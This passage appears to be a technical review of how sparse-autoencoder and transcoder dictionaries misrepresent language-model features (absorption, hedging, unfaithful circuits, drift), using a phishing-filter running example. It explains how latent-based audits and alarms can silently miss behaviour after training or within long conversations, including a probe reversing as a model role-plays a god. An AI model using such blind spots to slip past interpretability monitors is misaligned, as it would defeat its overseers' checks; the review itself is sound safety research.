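Researchers tested this prediction on toy data with two pairs of features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Each example contained one $x$ and one $y$. A small network compressed the examples to two dimensions, and the researchers trained autoencoders on the compressed data. When the $x$ and $y$ in each example had equal strength, all five autoencoders in the main test learned joint directions such as $x_2 + y_1$, and only one found any original feature. The joint directions were even cleaner when the strengths varied independently.

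Critics replied that the autoencoders had worked correctly. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and nothing in these examples singled out the pair the researchers had in mind. One critic added that the data varied most along the diagonals, so the joint directions were the natural way to describe it. One of the experimenters accepted this criticism of the equal-strength data but still saw a problem, since autoencoders are meant to recover the features the network started with.

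A fairer test includes examples with only one feature, because these mark out the original axes. When three quarters of the examples had only one feature, the autoencoders found the original features more often, but still not reliably. This is better evidence for a real bias, though not conclusive. Till pointed out that many of the autoencoders hadn't found the best solution to their training objective, perhaps because two dimensions are too few.

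In language models, the related pattern is feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues' 512-latent dictionary had one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their 16,384-latent dictionary had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that larger dictionaries were approaching the network's own, very fine-grained features. Till suggested that the network might represent only "the" and the topic, and that a larger dictionary simply has room for more combinations of the two.

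Till proposed deciding between these readings by adding a penalty for latents with similar directions. If the new dictionary had separate latents for "the" and for mathematics, one could check whether their directions add up to the old joint direction. A commenter tried such a penalty on a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. The penalty therefore seems to do little harm to reconstruction, but the commenter didn't report the addition test. Even if the directions did add up, that wouldn't show whether later layers use the sum or the separate directions.

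Another commenter pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary could have one latent for every possible input. It would reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent, but it would reveal nothing about the network's structure. Till doubted that a single-layer encoder could keep latents for similar inputs from firing together. Either way, good reconstruction and high sparsity don't show that a dictionary has found the network's features.

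### Absorption

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. Together the two latents cover the letter, and their labels are accurate. Absorption is a more serious fault, in which a general latent fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent carries the general latent's direction.

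Feature absorption arises when one feature implies another. For example, every message that asks for a bank password also asks for login details. With separate latents, such a message has a sparsity penalty of 2. If the "bank password" latent adds both directions and the "login details" latent stays off, the penalty falls to 1.41. The "login details" latent then responds to requests for login details except bank passwords, although its label probably won't mention the exception. An alarm on that latent would miss the messages a bank's customers most need to be warned about. The "bank password" latent would also look like a merged feature.

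Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy setting with four features at right angles. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both directions to the reconstruction.

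Follow-up experiments with the same four features found a milder form of absorption. When the strength of feature 0 varied slightly, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the specific one, correcting the proportions, and sometimes didn't fire at all. Absorption also occurred when feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of cases, if the sparsity penalty was high enough. So a strict hierarchy makes absorption likely, but a strong correlation can be enough to cause it.

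Chanin and colleagues studied absorption in a language model using a feature with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and compared linear probes with latents from published autoencoders. One latent in layer 3 seemed to track words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's positive results that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) But this latent did not fire on "short", and a latent for the word "short" fired instead, even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly.

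The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general S latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the general latent did. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had much effect. The model was therefore using information about the letter S that the dictionary had included in the "short" latent.

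Their metric turns this case into a count. They first find the latents that together best predict a given letter, adding another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Next they collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer also points slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and beats the runner-up by a clear margin. The absorption rate is

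$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of autoencoders on models from three families and found absorption in all of them. Absorption rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. No autoencoder's best latent matched the probe. In very sparse dictionaries, the first-letter latents raised few false alarms but missed many words, while in less sparse ones they did the opposite.

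These rates are probably too low. The metric ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter information to another token. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word has one and many words have a latent of their own. Nobody knows how often absorption affects a feature such as phishing, because nobody has a complete list of messages on which that feature should fire.

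### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries also merge features, for a different reason. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

In the simplest case, the dictionary has one latent and the network has two features at right angles, each of strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone in 30% of examples and together with feature 2 in another 10%. Feature 2 never occurs alone. If the latent points exactly along feature 1, the reconstruction misses feature 2 in 10% of examples, for an average squared error of 0.1. If the latent instead points along $d_1 + c\,d_2$, scaled to length one, and the encoder uses the same direction, the error is smallest at $c \approx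 0.30$, where it falls to about 0.07. The best latent is a mixture even though feature 1 occurs alone three times as often as it occurs with feature 2.

Suppose feature 1 is a request for login details and feature 2 is an urgent tone that occurs only with such requests. The mixed latent fires at 0.96 on a calm request and at 1.25 on an urgent one. Its strongest examples are all urgent, so an auditor could easily label it "urgent request for login details" and assume it fires only when both features are present.

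A higher sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often. A higher penalty can help when feature 2 sometimes occurs alone, since a mixed latent then fires on extra examples. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent mixes in a negative amount of feature 2, which again adds no penalty.

Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption creates an exception in the general latent's encoder and leaves its decoder unchanged. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used this difference to measure hedging in real models. They took a trained dictionary, added 64 latents, and continued training both the original and the enlarged version on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, adding the new ones should remove the borrowed components from them. The researchers therefore measured how far the old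 decoder directions had moved along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

Tests on Gemma 2 2B covered dictionaries with between 128 and 65,536 latents. Hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the largest dictionaries had some. The number of active latents and the choice of layer mattered much less. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so an auditor can't avoid both faults just by choosing the right size.

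### Transcoders that learn a different mechanism

In a transcoder, a false merge can also misrepresent how the network gets from its input to its output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example in which the true mechanism is known. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

With varied data, a transcoder learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made 5% of the data a single repeated input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent that detects this input and produces the whole output at once, and its latents for the three separate entries stopped firing on that input. As with a joint latent in an autoencoder, this happens because one active latent incurs a lower sparsity penalty than three.

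The network has no such unit, so the transcoder alone created this merge. In a mail filter, a scam email that appears thousands of times in the transcoder's training data could cause a similar merge. The transcoder might have one latent that combines the email's urgency, login request and sender, while the filter handles all three separately. The transcoder's predictions would be accurate on that email but might be wrong on a reworded version, because the latent responds to the email as a whole.

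Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the true network, each output depends only on its own input. In the faulty transcoder, the three outputs depend on one another's inputs near the repeated point. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorised latent, though it left some of the others slightly distorted. A transcoder could partly avoid the penalty with latents that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also doubts that matching the Jacobian exactly would be right for a real model, where superposition adds small effects that a good description should leave out. He presents this work as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

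Transcoders can also hide a merge. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model of logical operations to show that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. If urgency and a login request lead to "phishing", and "phishing" leads to a warning, the transcoder might show urgency and the login request each contributing directly to the warning, with no merged "phishing" feature in between. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder for their "harmful request" diagrams, so those diagrams could contain the same error. Their jailbreak experiment is less exposed to it because the refusal was a change in the model's own output.

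### Disagreement between dictionaries

Dictionaries trained on the same network can contain different latents, so a merge found in one may be missing from another. We might expect every dictionary to find a merge that reflects the network. Changing only the random starting point often changes most of the latents, as Barez and colleagues noted, and adding even 64 latents shifts the directions of those already there. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the latents its authors find as highly dependent on the text used to train the autoencoder.

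Average scores can hide this variation. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries from five random starting points and found that absorption and overlap scores hardly varied. But two dictionaries with the same absorption rate can absorb different words.

If a joint latent appears in only one of several dictionaries, an auditor has good reason to distrust it. Agreement between dictionaries is weaker evidence that the network itself merged the features, because all of the dictionaries minimise similar losses on similar text. If two features often occur together, training pushes each dictionary towards merging them.

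Another way to check latents is to decompose them. Bussmann and colleagues, whose work Chanin and colleagues describe, trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The last part looks very much like absorption, because a latent for a name would include a first-letter direction if the general latent for that letter did not activate on the name.

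This shows that a latent with a simple label can contain several more general directions, but not that the dictionary combined them. A network could recognise Einstein as a unit and then write "German" and "physicist" into the residual stream as facts about him, and the Einstein latent would contain the same parts. The second autoencoder also works only from directions and has its own sparsity constraint, so its parts need the same scrutiny as the original latents.

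### Remedies and what they cost

Matryoshka dictionaries, also from Bussmann and colleagues, are the best-known remedy for absorption. They order their latents and train nested groups of them, so that the first group must reconstruct the activations on its own, then the first two groups together, and so on. For group sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert h - \hat{h}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

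where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. A general latent in an early group can't rely on a specific latent in a later group to carry its direction, because the early group must also work without the later one.

However, the early groups are small dictionaries, which are prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging. They recommend adjusting how much each group counts towards the loss, which improves the balance between the two faults but eliminates neither.

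Jin and colleagues propose a penalty that compares latents across many inputs instead of one at a time. They first prove that both the L1 penalty and a fixed number of active latents favour absorption if reconstruction is equally good. (Equal reconstruction requires the two features to keep a fixed ratio of strengths, as with the joint latent above.) Their method, called C²R, finds for each latent $i$ the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

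$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \right)$$

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Here $Z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ over a batch of inputs, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative.

Suppose a batch has 20 requests for login details in general and five for bank passwords. With separate latents, the general latent fires on all 25 requests and the specific one fires on the five for bank passwords. With absorption, the specific latent still fires on those five, with an activation of 1.41, but the general latent fires only on the other 20.

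| | L1 penalty | Sum of norms in C²R |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | $25 + 5 = 30$ | $\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24$ |
| Absorption | $20 + 5\sqrt{2} \approx 27.1$ | $\sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$ |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, while the sum of norms is lower with separate latents. The result for the sum depends on how often the general feature occurs by itself. With one general request and five for bank passwords, the sum is about 4.69 with separate latents and 4.16 with absorption, so absorption lowers both measures. In this example, the sum is lower with separate latents only if the general feature occurs more often without the specific one than with it. Jin and colleagues state a similar condition for their guarantee and found that it held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ separately favours latents at right angles, because their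 penalty is zero.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. At the strength they chose, C²R reduced absorption and splitting without worsening reconstruction, but reconstruction began to worsen when they doubled the strength. Matryoshka dictionaries had even less of both problems, but were the only ones in the comparison with worse reconstruction. Training with C²R took slightly longer because it has to search for similar latents, though they avoided most of the extra work by searching in blocks and only at every fifth step.

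Another test measured how well a language model could use a latent's label to predict when the latent would fire. Scores were 0.924 for C²R, 0.921 for the same dictionary without C²R, and 0.912 for Matryoshka. These differences are small, and the test used only 15 unseen samples per latent, so it could easily miss the rare exceptions that absorption creates.

An auditor can't use either remedy to tell which latents match the network's features. C²R relies on the assumption that similar directions are usually redundant, but a network's own merged feature may have a direction close to those of its constituents. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could suppress distinct features whose directions partly overlap. If it did, a real merge would be missing from the dictionary, even though the dictionary would score better on every test for false merges.

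### Whether activations can settle the question

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that the problem has a more fundamental cause than the choice of penalty. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. Methods that analyze each layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations.

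Their main example is a variant of the coloured shapes described earlier, with two colours, two shapes and later layers that read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four latents will use one for each coloured shape, because then only one latent is active at a time, whereas separate latents for colour and shape would need two active at once. One could build a preference for separate colour and shape latents into the dictionary, but this requires knowing beforehand that the network treats the two properties separately.

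Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. The authors' reply to a commenter describes two sets of nine features, with three from each set active at a time. A dictionary of separate features needs 18 latents, with six active, while a dictionary of combinations needs 81, with nine active. A well-tuned autoencoder would therefore learn the separate features. But the network might use the 81 combinations because they suit its later computations. In both examples, the dictionary learns the sparser description, which may not be the one the network uses.

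A network may compute a direction that its later layers never use. The post describes ten neurons that together approximate $x^2$. Later layers use only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, and the other nine are by-products. An autoencoder trained on the neurons cannot identify which direction the later layers use.

One commenter replied that interventions can reveal which features matter, since changing a feature the model uses should change its output. The authors accept this as some evidence, but note that a direction close to a real feature has much the same effect. The problem is worse for a joint latent, because adding the "urgent login request" direction adds both constituents, so later layers will respond whether they read the combination or the parts.

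Another commenter argued that the distinction hardly matters. If a dictionary has latents for red squares and red circles, their combined effects on later layers should equal the effect of red, so the dictionary gives a valid description at a different level. The authors replied that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which describe the activations without error. If an auditor has to study later layers to learn which combinations matter, the activations alone aren't enough. The commenter's argument also requires latents that cover every red shape, which absorption makes hard to guarantee.

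The authors and their critics disagree less about what to do next. Several critics accepted that studying a single layer isn't enough, and the authors concede that their argument is "not a knockdown". They favour methods that use information from more of the network, such as transcoders, gradients or an analysis of the weights, but doubt that current versions solve all of these problems.

A joint latent can help an auditor who only wants to detect phishing messages, even if the network never computes the combination. It is less useful for predicting what the model will do after further training. If later layers respond to urgency and to login requests separately, training can remove one response and leave the other, while the joint latent keeps firing on the same messages.

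## How a merged feature's meaning changes

Suppose an auditor has ruled out these faults, so the network does compute a phishing feature, one latent matches it, and the label "credential phishing" is correct. Further training can still make the label wrong, and the usual check, reading the latent's strongest examples, can miss the change.

### The phishing feature under three kinds of drift

Let the feature be

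$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + r + s - 2.5)$$

where $u$, $r$ and $s$ again stand for the urgent tone, the request for login details and the unknown sender, each either 0 or 1. The feature fires at 0.5 on a message with all three constituents and stays at 0 on every other message. In a sample of 100,000 messages, 100 have all three constituents and 400 have exactly two. The feature fires 100 times, and the label fits every time.

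Now suppose that training lowers the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5, which is trigger drift. The feature now activates at 0.5 on messages with two constituents and at 1.5 on messages with three. It fires on 500 messages, and 400 of them (80%) don't fit the label. These might include a colleague's urgent request for a shared password or a stranger's "last chance" advertisement. Every message with three constituents still scores higher than every message with two, so the 20 strongest examples all fit, and an auditor reading down from the top would see 100 correct examples before the first wrong one. Comparing the feature's direction before and after training wouldn't reveal the change either, because the direction stays the same.

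The feature's average value over the sample rises from 0.0005 to 0.0035. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines a latent's drift as the change in this average. But the average would have risen by the same amount if training had only multiplied the feature's output by seven, and the label would still be right. The paper also tracks how often each latent fires, which would distinguish this scaling from a change in the feature's meaning.

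As an example of direction drift, suppose the network keeps the original threshold but now writes $m$ at 60° to the old direction. Later layers have adjusted, so the model behaves as before on the same 100 messages. But a latent aimed along the old direction picks up only $0.5 \times \cos 60° = 0.25$, so it never fires if it needs an input of at least 0.3.

As an example of use drift, suppose that a later layer multiplies $m$ by 4 to get a score for showing a warning. A company then fine-tunes the model to answer every message helpfully. The fine-tuning leaves $m$ itself unchanged, but the weight from $m$ to the warning falls to 0, and a new weight of 4 connects $m$ to a reply with the requested details.

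| | Before | Trigger drift | Direction drift | Use drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that activate the feature | 100 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Share of these that fit the label | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the old latent when all three constituents are present | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Warning score on the same message | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

### Why merged features are more exposed to trigger drift

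A merged feature is more exposed to trigger drift than its constituents, because what activates it depends on their strength as well as on its own weights. Suppose the phishing feature's own weights stay fixed while training weakens its three constituents from 1 to 0.8. Each constituent still fires on the same messages, so its label is still right. But the three now add up to 2.4, which is below the threshold, so the phishing feature never fires. If training instead strengthens them to 1.3, any two add up to 2.6, and the phishing feature fires weakly on the 400 messages with two constituents.

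Drift in a constituent's direction can have the same effect. If the login-request feature rotates by more than 60° while the phishing unit still reads the old direction, the unit receives less than half of the feature's activation. The total then falls below 2.5, and the phishing feature stops activating.

A conjunction also misses every case that any of its constituents misses. If the login-request, urgency and unknown-sender features each stop firing on a different tenth of phishing messages, the phishing feature stops firing on three tenths of them. It is partly protected from its constituents' false alarms, though. If the login-request feature starts to fire on requests for a phone number, the phishing feature fires on them only when the message is also urgent and the sender unknown. A union, by contrast, inherits every false alarm but misses a case only if all its constituents do.

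Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, give a more general reason to expect this. In their account, a network forgets a first task when training on a second rotates or rescales its features' directions, so that the features overlap, fade or no longer match what later layers read. They conjecture that these changes compound with depth, since a later feature depends on everything that produced it. They also expect fading, which silenced the phishing feature above, to be more likely than rotation, because any single layer can weaken a feature on its own. Their experiments use a toy model and an image classifier, so we don't know how large the effect is in language models.

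There is no similar reason to expect more direction drift, because the network writes a merged feature along a direction like any other. Use drift is harder to judge. Several later computations often use the same merged feature, so its use can change in more places, but just as many computations can use a constituent.

### Features tracked through pretraining

The largest changes in meaning probably happen during pretraining, which starts from random weights. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, followed latents through pretraining in several small language models, mainly Pythia 410M. Their method, SAE-Track, trains a dictionary on the first saved copy of the model, uses it as the starting point for a dictionary on the next copy, and repeats this to the end of pretraining. Each latent keeps its number, so the researchers can compare what it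 responds to at different stages.

The study distinguishes token-level latents, which fire on one particular token such as "century", from concept-level latents, which fire on several related tokens. A latent for user authentication, for example, might fire on "authentication" and on "getRole()" in code. Token-level latents were present before training, while concept-level latents formed gradually. We would expect this if networks build unions as they learn, although the study didn't test whether the network computes the concepts from the tokens.

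In a random sample of 256 latents, some kept responding to the same token throughout, while others shifted to a new token or a broader concept. A third group began as noise and came to respond to related tokens. Meanings could also narrow. One latent for the word "firm" initially fired on phrases such as "hold firm" as well as "oil firm", but by the end its strongest examples were all about companies. If an auditor had labelled it "the word 'firm'" at the start, that label would have become too broad.

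Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder direction throughout training with its final direction. The similarity was often low early on, rose quickly midway through and then levelled off. Many latents kept rotating even after their meaning had apparently settled, which is the drift that Barez and colleagues describe.

However, a latent may not follow the same feature throughout training. Xu and colleagues warn that strict tracking isn't possible, because dictionaries vary between training runs and saved copies of the model may be too far apart for a latent to keep its place. Some of the shifts could therefore come from the dictionary. The researchers found the same overall trends when they tracked latents backwards from the final model, so these trends probably don't depend on the order of training. The backward tracking doesn't show whether any single latent followed the same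 feature throughout.

Another of their measures avoids much of this problem. For each latent, they took the 25 examples that activated it most strongly at the end of pretraining and calculated

$$M(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_{\text{top 25}}(t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}_{\text{random}}(t)$$

where each term is the average similarity between the model's activations on pairs of examples at step $t$. The examples stay the same throughout, so the measure doesn't require a latent to keep its identity. For most concept-level latents it rose smoothly, without a sudden jump. It should be high at the end, because the examples were the final latent's favourites, but nothing in the calculation forces the rise to be gradual.

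The judgement that a latent's meaning has settled is less reliable, because people make it by reading the latent's strongest examples. In the phishing case, the 25 strongest examples all fit the label even after the threshold had fallen.

### Language features after training on images

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so an auditor is more likely to already have feature labels, which fine-tuning could make outdated. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which connects an image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They took existing dictionaries for Llama and trained them further on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 image-question pairs. They counted a latent as "adapted" if it responded to visual input and its direction was among the quarter that had rotated most. About 5% of the latents met both conditions.

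Among these, they looked for latents that were more active on questions about position, which used words such as "left" or "behind". They then replaced the questions with a neutral request to describe where the objects were, and discarded any latent that stopped firing. This excludes latents that respond only to particular words, but a latent for the general idea of position could still pass without using the image, because the neutral request also mentions position.

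The model relies on these directions. When the researchers removed the direction of a latent for "above", accuracy on questions about that relation fell by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points on general questions about images. Removing random latents from the same layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing any of five other latents for spatial relations lowered it by 8 to 13 points.

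It is less clear that the latents' meaning changed. Naghashyar and colleagues don't report what these latents responded to before the visual training. Llama could already read sentences about one object being above another, so the "above" latent may have kept its meaning and started to respond to images as well as words. That would be a mild form of trigger drift. The test for rotation is also relative. It selects the quarter of latents that rotated most, even if none rotated far. When the researchers trained the dictionaries only on the text part of the input, the dictionaries' directions stayed close to the originals in every layer. The study is therefore also evidence that most language features survive visual training.

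### Changes within a conversation

A direction can also change its apparent meaning while the model's weights stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, together with each possible answer. They trained a linear probe to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and measured its performance by

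$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[ \phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-) \right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the correct and wrong answers to question $q_i$. A positive margin means that the probe generally scores correct answers higher, and a negative one means that it has the two the wrong way round.

Lampinen and colleagues reversed the first probe with a short prompt. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, the margin became negative. Perhaps the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, whether or not it was true. They therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to learn something that tracked the truth in both.

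The second probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about that topic, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

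The model's role seems to matter more than the subject. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Replaying a conversation written by another model had much the same effect as a live one, but science-fiction stories had much less effect. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

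Lampinen and colleagues also tested interventions. In a fresh conversation, pushing the activations along a certain direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". The same push still made "yes" more likely after the conversation about consciousness, but it made "no" more likely after the one about chakras. This resembles use drift, though they used a different direction from the probe's, taken from an earlier point in the text, just before the answer.

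The phishing example shows how context can have this kind of effect. Suppose the unit also reads a feature $k$, which is 1 if the user has mentioned a recent attack on their account:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + r + s + k - 2.5)$$

When $k = 1$, two of the other three constituents are enough, as if training had lowered the threshold to 1.5. An auditor who tests the model on isolated messages always tests it at $k = 0$ and never sees this effect.

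Arguably, nothing has drifted here, because $k$ was always a constituent and the label left it out. Likewise, the factuality probe may always have tracked something like "what the current character would assert", which matches the truth until the character changes. The study's role-play explanation suggests this. Either way, the auditor has much the same problem, because a label based on short prompts can be wrong in a long conversation. But the study covers only a few conversations, and it measured the activations after the answer had appeared, so it can't show that the probe's direction influenced the answer. We also don't know whether factuality is a merged feature.

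### Mechanisms that survive fine-tuning

Two earlier studies give good reason to expect stability, at least when fine-tuning is moderate. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 7B keeps track of objects. A prompt listed which object was in each of seven boxes, and the model had to name the contents of one box. The researchers found 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the full model when the outputs of all the other heads were replaced with their averages. They then repeated this test with the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

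| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads scored close to zero. The two arithmetic models had added heads, bringing the total to about 175, but they kept most of the original ones, and each group of heads did the same job as before.

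In a further test, Prakash and colleagues took the output of the heads that retrieve the answer in the arithmetic models and copied it into the original Llama. The original model's accuracy rose to the level of the fine-tuned models. Its later layers could evidently use the fine-tuned heads' output, so the directions can't have moved far, which is strong evidence against direction drift in this mechanism.

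It is less informative about trigger drift. When the phishing feature's threshold falls from 2.5 to 1.5, its inputs and output direction stay the same, but it responds more strongly to messages with all three constituents. A researcher who tested only those messages could reasonably describe this as an improvement to an existing mechanism, because the problem appears only on messages with two constituents.

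In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuning that appears to remove an ability. They trained small transformers to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (which controls the size of each update), they could recover much of the old ability by removing 5 to 15 neurons. They concluded that fine-tuning had left the ability largely intact and added a small "wrapper" that changed its result.

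They found something similar in models that write short stories. Fine-tuning reduced the share of one model's stories that had a plot twist to 12%, the same as in a model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the first model produced them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%, so the first had evidently kept some of what it had learned before fine-tuning.

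A wrapper is a case of use drift, because the old computation continues but the rest of the network uses the result differently. Jain and colleagues' findings therefore suggest that a feature's label often remains accurate after light fine-tuning, but that an auditor can't infer the model's behaviour from the feature's activity.

### What makes a feature move

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) supports Jain and colleagues' observation that larger learning rates change a model more. It reports that smaller learning rates led to less feature drift in the language model OLMo 1B, and that most of the difference arose early in fine-tuning. The loss on the fine-tuning data was similar at every learning rate, so two models can learn a new task about equally well but differ in how much their features have changed.

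*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, kept most of its features and gave more weight to those useful for the new task. However, the training method penalised adding or removing features, so the result shows that a model can learn by reusing its features, but not that it would do so without the penalty.

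The amount of change also depends on how one measures it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the activations of the fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original model's, while the similarity of the latents in a fixed dictionary fell as low as 0.56. Both measures changed more in the late layer than in the early one, perhaps because changes compound with depth or because fine-tuning acts most strongly on the layers closest to the output.

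Masip and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why some features move and others don't. In their simplified model, one readout direction $w$ produces the answer to the new task, and the average change in the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$ at each training step is

$$\Delta d_i = -\eta \Big( \sum_j \gamma_j C_{ij} - \beta_i \Big) w$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma_j$ is how strongly the readout relies on feature $j$, $C_{ij}$ is the average product of the activations of features $i$ and $j$, and $\beta_i$ is how well feature $i$ predicts the new answer. If feature $i$ never occurs in the new data, $C_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are both zero, so its direction doesn't change unless the training method also shrinks all weights over time. The largest changes occur when the feature is active but now predicts a different answer.

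On this account, fine-tuning a mail filter on poetry should leave the phishing feature unchanged, while fine-tuning the filter to comply with urgent requests for passwords should create strong pressure to change that feature. This fits Prakash and colleagues' results, since training on arithmetic or ordinary conversation creates little pressure to change how a model tracks objects. Jain and colleagues' tasks conflicted with the original ones, but the old abilities mostly survived, perhaps because the learning rate was low.

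The simplified model also lets each feature's direction move independently. In a real network, features share weights, so training on poetry could still change how the early layers compute urgency. The phishing feature would then respond to different messages, even though the new data contained no phishing.

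## Comparing a model before and after training through a dictionary

An auditor who has labelled one model's latents will want to reuse the labels after the next round of training. The auditor can keep the old dictionary, train it further on the new model's activations, or fit one dictionary to both models. Researchers call this kind of comparison between models "model diffing". With any of these methods, a latent can behave differently because the model has changed or only because the dictionary fits the two models differently.

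### What a stale dictionary costs

Evidence on whether old dictionaries still work is mixed. Two recent papers cite the same 2024 post, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* by Kissane and colleagues, for opposite conclusions. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that dictionaries can transfer, while *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* cites it as evidence that reconstruction is fragile after fine-tuning.

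To calculate what staleness costs, Gupte and colleagues use a simplified dictionary with $k$ directions at right angles and no ReLU or sparsity penalty. It reconstructs an activation vector by projecting it onto the space that these directions span. If the directions are the columns of $W$, the projection is $P = WW^\top$, and the average error is

$$\mathcal{L}(P; \Sigma) = \mathbb{E}\lVert h - Ph \rVert_2^2 = \mathrm{tr}[(I - P)\Sigma]$$

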